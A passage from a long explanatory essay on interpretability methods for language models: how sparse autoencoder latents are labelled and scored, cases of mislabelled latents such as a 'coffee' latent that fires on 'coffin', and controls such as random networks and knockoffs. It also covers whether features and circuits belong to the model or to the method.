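3. That model writes a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms".
4. The researchers give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the latent will be active.
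5. They compare the predictions with the real activations. The better the match, the higher the label's score.

In an early version of the test, the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scores that take less compute. For some of these, the scoring model only has to distinguish passages that activate the latent from passages that don't.

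The five steps involve only inputs. In the toy network, h1 and h2 would both be labeled "French sentences" with a perfect score, although h2 has no effect on the output. Dictionaries can also score almost as high without being fully trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.87 for dictionaries with parts frozen at random values and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A more demanding test is to replace the latents' real activations with the ones a language model predicts from the labels, and see whether the network still works. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tried this in 2025, with mostly negative results.

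### A high score for a latent that misses most coffee

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 passages, of which 200 mention coffee, and a latent labelled "coffee" is active on 50.

| | Latent active | Latent silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions coffee | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Doesn't mention coffee | 5 | 9,795 | 9,800 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The label correctly describes 90% of the passages that activate the latent, but the latent does not activate on 78% of the passages about coffee (155 of 200).

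The score can hide this. Suppose the scoring model is given the 50 active passages and 50 silent ones drawn at random, and predicts "active" whenever a passage mentions coffee. It classifies 45 of the active passages correctly. On average, fewer than one of the 50 silent passages mentions coffee (50 × 155 / 9,950 ≈ 0.8), so it classifies about 49 of them correctly, and the label scores 94%. If the researcher had drawn all the silent passages from the 155 that mention coffee, the same label would have scored 45%.

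So the choice of silent passages matters a great deal. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, pick silent sentences that closely resemble the active ones, which makes a wrong label easier to catch. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and fail to reflect that one latent may respond to several unrelated things. To fix this, they write each label as a set of components and revise it repeatedly.

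In a follow-up, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to latents that researchers had labelled "reasoning". They suspected that these latents respond to words that often accompany reasoning, as "therefore" might. They inserted such words into other text to see whether this activated the latents. They also had a language model write two kinds of counterexample: reasoning that doesn't activate the latent, and non-reasoning text that does. They found no latents that they could call genuine reasoning features.

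### Latents that miss their own kind of text

When a latent labelled "coffee" is inactive on a passage about coffee, the latent may be unreliable or the label may be wrong. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test the latent without using its label. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that already activate it.

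Researchers studied a dictionary of about a million latents for a middle layer of a small Gemma 2 model. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini the latent's automatic label, and the new passages activated the latent less often. They think some labels were too general.

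Of the 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (under 2%) on no more than a fifth. The new passages may not have been similar enough to the originals, so annotators compared passages with a latent's original examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had not activated the latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

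Most well-labelled latents in this sample respond to their own kind of text, but you can't tell from a high label score which ones don't. Tian and colleagues also had to drop nearly four-fifths of the 10,000 latents they began with, because those latents were rarely active or needed longer passages, so nobody knows how sensitive they are.

Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million latents, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause is what David Chanin and colleagues call absorption. A latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead. Training encourages this by rewarding dictionaries that keep few latents active.

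A latent with high sensitivity can still have the wrong name. Suppose the 50 passages in the coffee example are all about espresso machines, and the latent is also active on every new passage about them. Its sensitivity is perfect, but it should have been named "espresso machines".

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet with an open model, Llama 3.1. They used public dictionaries with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They counted a latent as matching a human concept only if it was reliably active when the concept appeared in the input and changing the latent changed the same concept in the output.

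One coffee latent, in layer 18, did well on both tests. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee words in German and Japanese translations of the same text. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when the latent was left unchanged, but wrote about coffee when it was strengthened.

A latent in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on "coffin" as well. When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". They found several other bad labels:

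- A latent labelled with the word "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals".
- A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on a photographer's exposure settings.
- A latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was silent on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".
- A latent for discussions of climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens (words or pieces of words).

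Ronge and colleagues think latents like the coffin one undermine the claim that dictionaries contain human concepts. But "words beginning with 'coff'" fits both that latent's activations and the steering result, so the latent can be interpreted and only its label was wrong. A latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" is harder to interpret. It was active on "Racing Pigeon", but strengthening it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. This happened at all three strengths the researchers tried, and nothing in the latent's activating texts suggested it would.

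Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee. For each, the researchers chose ten terms to fit its label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The matching latent was the most active of the five on only two of the lists. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the labels lack discriminant evidence, although ten terms per label is a small test.

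Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use these methods where safety is critical. These failures support Lewis Smith's objection to treating a list of features as a guarantee, but they matter less to someone who only wants to find interesting passages.

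### Removing a latent to test its name

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a rate, though for a simpler kind of name. The study trained dictionaries on two layers in each of two small Pythia models. It named each latent after the next token that was most overrepresented where the latent was active. For example, if "coffee" comes next far more often than usual when a latent is active, the latent is named "coffee".

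The researchers took the 150 latents with the strongest associations from each layer, 600 in all. They could test 405 of these. Nearly all the others had names that appeared too rarely in the test data.

They then removed each latent's contribution and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Write ΔL_C for the increase in prediction error where the named token comes next, and ΔL_other for the increase everywhere else. The test score is

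S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A name passes if S is above 1.96 and ΔL_C is above zero. Suppose removing the "coffee" latent increases the error by 0.30 where "coffee" comes next and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10. Then S is 2.5 and the name passes. If the error rose by 0.30 everywhere, S would be 0. The latent would matter to the model, but not to "coffee" in particular.

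Of the 405 latents, 45% passed. For comparison, the researchers tested latents with different names that were about equally active on the same tokens, and only 0.5% of those passed. So a name based on association is evidence of what a latent does, but even among the strongest associations, more than half failed the test.

A name that fails the test may still be right, because the test might miss real effects. To measure how often it does, the researchers removed directions that they had calculated would influence the named token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these. In that model, 40% of the latents passed the test, and none of the comparison latents did. In the larger model, removing such directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. Even for the smaller model, 90% may overstate the sensitivity, since a latent could have a real effect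 that is weaker than that of a direction chosen for its influence.

The result also depends on how researchers change the latent. When they switched latents on where they are normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. None of these figures measures how often a written label such as "mentions of coffee and related terms" would pass.

### What switches a latent on and what it does

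A latent might be active on the request "Answer in French, please" and make French words more likely to come next. Someone could correctly name it "requests for French" based on its inputs, or "French words next" based on its effect.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) work out both names from the weights, without running any text through the model. A latent's encoder weights determine which activations switch it on, so comparing them with the model's embeddings shows which input tokens switch it on. Its decoder weights give the direction it adds to the activations. Comparing that direction with the weights that produce the model's predictions shows which output tokens it makes more likely. Liu and Deng count a name as clear if the top ten tokens are similar to one another and the latent's influence is concentrated on few tokens.

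In Llama 3.1, latents with clear input names were very common in the early layers but almost absent a third of the way through. The share with clear output names rose from near zero to over half in the last layer. The exact shares depend on Liu and Deng's cutoffs, but the trend was much the same when they changed the cutoffs. The coffin latent is in layer 29 of 32, where clear output names are more common than clear input names, so "makes words beginning with 'coff' more likely" might be a better name for it than any description of its inputs.

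Liu and Deng checked the output names by removing latents. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing a latent with a clear output name changed the score of that latent's top token more than removing a comparable latent did. They also found latents that strongly affect which words the next layer attends to. A list of tokens would leave out most of what those latents do.

Some labelling methods already use a latent's output side. A labelling prompt from the research group EleutherAI lists the tokens that a latent promotes alongside the passages that activate it. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction alone.

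An input name can't simply stand in for an effect name, for a reason that the toy network makes plain. Suppose its output were

3 × h1 + c × (h1 − h2)

for some unknown number c. On every real sentence h1 equals h2, so the second term is zero and the network outputs 3 for French and 0 for anything else, whatever c is. But adding 1 to h1 changes the output by 3 + c, which could be any number, including a negative one. No amount of ordinary text would reveal c.

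*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a way that ordinary prompts never do, observations of ordinary prompts can't determine the size or direction of its effect unless we can rule out extra terms like this one on other grounds. Anyone with the weights can learn more about the effect by calculating the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activations change.

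In one example, Gemma 2 gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method picked out 39 latents associated with this kind of question. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so the 23rd had been making the right answer less likely.

Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their main results, but it is consistent with those results. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from association were correct in 17% to 35% of cases. They may have done worse than chance because the probe read only the last position in the prompt and so predicted no change for latents that are inactive there.

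Effect names have their own difficulty because an effect can change with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. If a latent always had the same effect, these changes would all lie along one direction. That was rare in all three kinds of dictionary they tested on Gemma 2.

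A latent can be tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, or it can help with an operation, such as copying. In one copying task, a prompt made of random words contains a sequence followed by "enlarged", and later repeats the sequence. The right continuation is "enlarged", but in another prompt it would be some other word. A good name for a latent that helps with this task might be "copy what came next last time", but no list of the tokens it promotes would suggest that name.

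Operation latents mostly had scattered effects. Fact latents more often had effects concentrated in a few directions, though seldom in just one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Hoang and colleagues selected the two groups by different methods and had thousands of fact latents but at most 78 operation latents for any one task.

### Which name each position would accept

The coffin latent shows how far the positions differ. The table gives the name that each would probably allow.

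| Position | Name for the latent in layer 29 |
| --- | --- |
| Wording must match the test | "Active on 'coffee' and 'coffin'"; separately, "suppressing it removed 'coffin' from a continuation" |
| "Represents" requires set conditions | "Represents that a word begins with 'coff'", once someone shows that the model uses this information for a task and could get it wrong |
| Realism | The name of whichever variable the model's own computation uses, if the latent matches one |
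| Empiricism | "The 'coff' latent", as a label for a dictionary entry that predicts some outputs |
| Pragmatism | "Coffee", for a search tool whose texts rarely mention coffins |
| Full understanding of mechanisms | No name until someone knows how the model computes it and what later layers do with it |
| New words for machine concepts | "Coffee_M", as a warning that it differs from the human concept |

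A wrong label matters most to realists, since an empiricist treats it only as a failed prediction. *Evaluating Explanations* treats the labels of the active latents as the natural-language explanation of a model's activations. On that approach, a wrong label adds a false statement to the explanation, and a model writing about a funeral would seem to be thinking of coffee.

The name of the coffee latent in layer 18 is easier to agree on, because its input name and its effect name are the same. But it did not activate on "ristretto", "portafilter" and "crema" in a passage about a barista, and nobody has measured what share of all mentions of coffee it misses. People who want wording to match the test could say that it responds to many coffee words and that strengthening it made the model write about coffee. They couldn't treat its failure to activate as evidence that a text is unrelated to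 coffee.

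## Whether features and circuits belong to the model or to the method

Even an accurate name for a latent describes an entry in a dictionary that researchers trained. A second dictionary trained on the same model might have different entries, and a different search method might find a different circuit. For a realist, at least some of these latents and circuits must be parts of the network that exist regardless of the method. An instrumentalist can accept that the method helped to create them, as long as people can use them to predict what the network does.

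### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations x from latent values f1, f2 and so on, none of them negative, as

x̂ = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and b is a fixed offset. In a common design, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for active latents, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ. Other designs limit how many latents can be active at once.

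The formula for x̂ can only add directions together, so the autoencoder produces a list of directions however the network works. The penalty favours descriptions with few active latents, whether or not the network itself uses only a few things at a time. Sparse, linear features from an autoencoder are therefore not enough on their own to show that the model's own features are sparse and linear, or even to count as evidence for it.

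*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that a group of latents in GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. If the network works out "three days after Monday" by moving around this circle, a list of separate day latents leaves out the arrangement that the calculation depends on.

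The penalty also explains why a dictionary finds the diagonal in the toy network. On a French sentence, the activations are (1, 1). Two latents, one along h1 and one along h2, would each have the value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, would have the value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations exactly, so the smaller penalty leads training to the diagonal.

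*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only learns to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The dictionary would be the same even if the network computed its output differently. For example, three networks could have the outputs 3 × h1, 3 × h2 and 1.5 × (h1 + h2). If they give identical answers and have identical activations for every sentence, an autoencoder trained on h1 and h2 finds the diagonal in all three. But the diagonal is the direction that determines the output only in the third network.

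The diagonal passes every interchange intervention, just as h1 does, so swapping values along it doesn't reveal the difference. To find it, a researcher has to patch in states that no real sentence produces, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the latent has half its usual value for French.

| Activations patched in | Prediction from h1 | Prediction from the latent | Toy network's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
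| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A realist would conclude that h1 is the network's French feature and that the penalty produced the diagonal. An instrumentalist has no reason to prefer either if she only cares about real sentences, but she would also choose h1 if she wanted to predict the last two rows.

### Fifty attributes and a giraffe

The same penalty can hide a much richer mechanism. A network might draw animals by combining about fifty attributes, such as a long neck, hooves and patches. Each attribute would have its own direction at right angles to the others, and later layers would draw whichever attributes were present.

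Say a giraffe has 16 of these attributes, each with an activation of 1. A dictionary of attributes needs 16 active latents to describe it, for a penalty of 16λ. A single latent that points along the sum of the 16 directions needs an activation of 4, for a penalty of 4λ. A dictionary with thousands of latents has room for one latent per common animal, and researchers who inspect it will find a "giraffe" latent.

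The giraffe latent would do well on the usual tests, even though no part of the network handles giraffes specifically. It is active on giraffes, removing it removes the giraffe from the picture, and steering along it adds one. Someone who wants to know how the network would draw a giraffe with a short neck can tell at once from the fifty attributes, but learns little from a list of animals.

Here the instrumentalist has as much reason as the realist to prefer the attributes, because they predict more. She can still use the giraffe latent to find pictures of giraffes.

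### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether something like this happens in real dictionaries. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of completeness was to train dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 and move latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent mostly duplicates what was already there. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". This suggests that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

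To test whether latents are atomic, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

To check these breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

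Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features. A small dictionary misses some features, and the sparsity penalty tends to make a large one combine features, as in Smith's example of the coloured shapes. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The second autoencoder is built on the same assumptions as the first, so it would try to fit a sparse sum of directions to "Einstein" whether or not the network builds Einstein that way. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was reconstructing. Some of its pieces look odd, such as "Californian cities" for a latent about the Android operating system. To show that the model uses the pieces, someone would have to change "Germany" inside "Einstein" and find that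 the model's answers about his nationality changed while its answers about his physics did not.

These results make it hard to defend the realist view that the model's features are the latents of one particular dictionary, whereas an instrumentalist already expects to choose a dictionary for each purpose. The results don't refute realism about features in general, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

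### Training the dictionary again

If a dictionary lists the features a model really has, training the dictionary again should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia, a small language model. Both used the same text in the same order, and only the random starting values differed. They then matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall.

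Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3.

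Latents that were active more often tended to be shared, so rare latents might help account for such low figures. Meaningless latents might too, but some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. In one run, a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases had a label score of 0.865, and its partner in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction. After nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

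Agreement between dictionaries fell as they grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for dictionaries trained with the penalty on latent values than for those that allow a fixed number of active latents. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every dictionary in Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random numbers, which may explain any agreement among them.

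Smith expected good enough dictionaries to converge if the strong feature hypothesis were true, but these dictionaries became less alike as they got larger. A realist can reply that training gets stuck at different imperfect solutions, each containing some of the true features. If so, she can't treat an entry in one dictionary as a discovery without checking others.

Agreement between runs wouldn't settle the matter for her either, because a consistent bias in the method can lead to consistent results. Every run on the toy network would produce the same diagonal latent, which is still not the unit that the network uses.

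With real models, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations, made by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known list of 3,200. The data fitted the autoencoders' assumptions exactly, and every dictionary had the right size and sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, three of the designs recovered almost none of the 3,200 (one found only 3), although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. The fourth design, which fixes the number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

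So an autoencoder can recover true features in principle, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has. The successful design is of a kind whose runs agreed less with each other in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, which is another reason not to treat agreement between runs as a measure of truth.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

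*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks. The simplest is to apply a method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so whatever the method finds there can't have come from training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then labelled a sample of each autoencoder's latents. The label scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones.

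The likely reason is that a random network still treats each word consistently. The word "papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers scramble that list but leave it distinguishable from the lists for other words. A dictionary can therefore find a latent for "papers", which is easy to label accurately. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's numbers with new random numbers every time the word appeared, label scores fell to about chance.

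Some labels also overstated what the latents represented. One latent in a randomised model was active on "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville", but its label described individuals or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with another measure, how widely a latent's activity spreads over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while latents in random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. They say that dictionaries may well capture real computation in trained models, but that a high average label score doesn't show it.

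*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* adds another control with its frozen dictionaries. It uses a normally trained model but fixes parts of the dictionary at random values or keeps its directions close to random ones. Besides their high label scores, these dictionaries scored 0.69 on a probing test, where fully trained ones scored 0.72. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

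One of the controls is less random than it sounds. It kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or above, which allows a learned component with up to 0.6 of the direction's length. That leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with over two thousand dimensions. Still, a realist can't cite any of these scores as evidence that a dictionary's directions belong to the model.

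### Probing a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 30 of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, so the score is unremarkable. If none match it, p is about 0.01.

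The paper applied this to probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT did well enough that none of the trained layers passed the test. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers passed.

The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it comes with the words themselves, and a probe trained on any network that keeps words distinct can learn that "terrible" usually appears in bad reviews. The test shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the network learned.

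The answer also depends on what the researcher randomises. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations on their names. The random copies kept the trained model's initial list of numbers for each word, and those numbers alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers slightly improved it. Most of the location information was therefore already in the initial numbers, which the model had also learned.

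An instrumentalist who only wants to sort film reviews can use the probe whether or not it passes the control test, because it works. She needs the test only if she wants to make claims about what the model has learned. A realist has reason to withdraw the claim that "BERT learned to represent sentiment in this layer" if the probe fails. If it passes, that rules out one alternative explanation but does not show whether the model uses the information.

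### Sorting latents from noise

Tests on random networks evaluate a method as a whole, but researchers also want to know which individual latents to trust. Among tens of thousands of latents, hundreds will seem associated with any given property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical technique that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

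Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents in a dictionary for a small Pythia model and recorded their values on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The steps were:

1. Make an artificial copy of each latent, the knockoff, that has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but adds no information about whether the review is positive.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all the latents and all the knockoffs.
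3. For each latent, subtract the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the latent's own coefficient. Call the result W.
4. Select the latents whose W is above a threshold t.

A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with W below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones have got above t by luck. The method picks the smallest t for which

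(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents, about a quarter. On average, no more than a tenth of such selections should be false.

That guarantee depends on good knockoffs. Enkhbayar made them by treating the latents as if they followed a bell curve, which is a poor description of latents that are zero on most inputs. Enkhbayar also reports that W was 5.4 times as large for selected latents as for rejected ones, which is unsurprising because the method selected them for having a large W.

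It also goes too far in calling the other 75% noise or spurious correlations. The method can miss real associations, especially when latents are duplicates. If a dictionary had separate latents for h1 and h2, a knockoff of h1 would have to match h2 so closely that it would be nearly identical to h1, and it would be about as useful to the classifier as the original. The method could then reject both latents even though each predicts French perfectly.

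More importantly, the test measures how closely a latent is associated with the labels that people gave the reviews. The diagonal latent would pass a test for French even if the network ignored both activations. The selected latents are a good shortlist for an instrumentalist who wants to predict sentiment, but a realist needs to intervene on them before saying that the model uses any of them.

### More than one circuit

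A circuit is a selection of a network's parts, such as attention heads and neurons. These parts exist whatever method researchers use, but more than one selection of them can explain the same behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a small example that matches the toy network with a backup, whose output is 3 × max(h1, h2), except for the factor of 3. A circuit is faithful if it still reproduces the network's behaviour when a researcher ablates everything outside it. If she ablates by setting activations to zero, three circuits are perfectly faithful: h1 alone, h2 alone, and the pair.

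Requiring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves both h1 and h2 as candidates. Swapping the two activations leaves the network unchanged, so no other criterion, such as simplicity or elegance, can choose between them unless it depends on their labels.

More experiments can help narrow down the circuits. If the researcher sets h1 to 1 on an English sentence, the network outputs 3, but the circuit with only h2 predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting h2 to 1 rules out the circuit with only h1 in the same way, which leaves only the pair. The experiment that excluded the pair and the experiments that single it out all seem reasonable, which shows how much the result depends on the researcher's choice of experiment.

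In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of small networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including for random networks. It also reports that many incompatible circuits remained after they required each circuit to be both faithful and minimal.

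The same network can also seem to run different algorithms. For example, a network might compare two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, by adding the activations max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) to get its output. One researcher might say that the first activation detects a without b, the second detects b without a, and the output detects either. Another might say that a zero in the first activation means "if a, then b", a zero in the second means "if b, then a", and a zero in the output means that both hold. A realist needn't worry about choosing between these accounts, because they agree about every intervention, but the circuits with only h1 and only h2 are a problem for her because they make different predictions.

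### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

A researcher can set the parts outside a circuit to zero, to their average values, or to the values they take on another input chosen at random. In the network with the backup, this choice changes how faithful the circuit with h1 alone appears to be. The table assumes that half of all sentences are French.

| Value given to h2 | Output for English | Output for French | Sentences with the right output |
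| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| Its average, 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |
| Its value on a random sentence | 0 or 3, equally often | 3 | 75% |

All of these scores are correct. The first shows that h1 is enough when the backup is off, and the third shows that it often isn't when the backup carries information from the wrong sentence. But readers can't learn much about the network from "this circuit is 75% faithful" unless they also know how the rest of the network was ablated.

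*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar trouble in real language models. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that the results of patching depend on how researchers design the experiment, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that a popular method for discovering circuits gives different circuits after minor changes to its settings.

Once a researcher has chosen the inputs, the part of the network to change and the replacement value, the effect on the output is a fact about the network that anyone can measure. But that effect doesn't prove that the network carries out the task in that part. A realist can therefore be confident about the effects long before she has good reason to be confident about the circuit. An instrumentalist can use any circuit that helps her predict the network's behavior, but she shouldn't expect a circuit that passed a test using one kind of ablation to predict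 the results of another.

### Stable spaces and reliable controls

None of this shows that features and circuits are merely inventions. One possible defence is that researchers have been comparing the wrong things, since two dictionaries could use different latents to describe the same subspace (a set of directions together with all their combinations, such as a plane).

For example, one run might find four latents at right angles to one another, and another run might find four latents that are each an equal mixture of those, some added and some subtracted. Every cosine between the two sets would be 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule, but both sets would span the same four-dimensional space. If the activations were spread evenly through that space, the data would give no reason to prefer either set.

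It is unclear whether this explains much of the disagreement between real dictionaries, because Paulo and Belrose compared latents one at a time. If it does, a realist could claim that the model has a subspace for legal citations, for example, as Joshi and colleagues' broad definition of a feature allows. But she would have to give up the hope that each latent in the subspace has its own meaning. Stability would also not show that the model uses the subspace.

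Controls are a more practical defence. The dead salmon result didn't discredit brain scanning, because researchers could correct for the number of comparisons. Network researchers can run as many random copies of a model as they like, which nobody can do with a brain, and many of these controls take little compute. Comparison with a random network can rule out that a result comes only from the input text or the network's design, and knockoffs can limit chance associations. Neither control would reject the diagonal latent in the toy network, because two explanations fit all the ordinary data equally well.

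### When several descriptions are right

The remaining defence is that there are several descriptions, much as structuralists accept different coordinates, and that this is not a problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a version of this view. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but can have a best one once researchers have settled which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how to measure its mistakes.

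Write q for a question, such as what the network outputs if someone sets h1 to 1, and e for an explanation. The error of an explanation is then the average, over the chosen questions, of the difference between its answer and the network's:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several candidates tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

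In the original toy network, "three times h1" ties with the account based on the diagonal latent if the questions cover only real sentences. Adding the state (1, 0) breaks the tie. This result isn't arbitrary, because the network determined the answers even though the researcher chose the questions.

Both sides can accept this. An instrumentalist chooses questions that matter for her purpose, while a realist wants an explanation that holds for every question. The paper points out that the realist can't claim to have found that explanation until the evidence singles one out. More experiments can only help her, because an explanation that has already failed stays ruled out when questions are added. In a large network, though, every explanation short enough to understand may fail on some questions, and then she has to decide which failures matter.

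The comparison with coordinates has a limit. Converting h1 and h2 into u and v and back loses nothing. But two large dictionaries each leave out part of the activations, possibly different parts, so there may be no exact conversion between them. The circuit with only h1 and the circuit with only h2 also predict different results for setting h1 to 1 on an English sentence, and only one prediction is correct.
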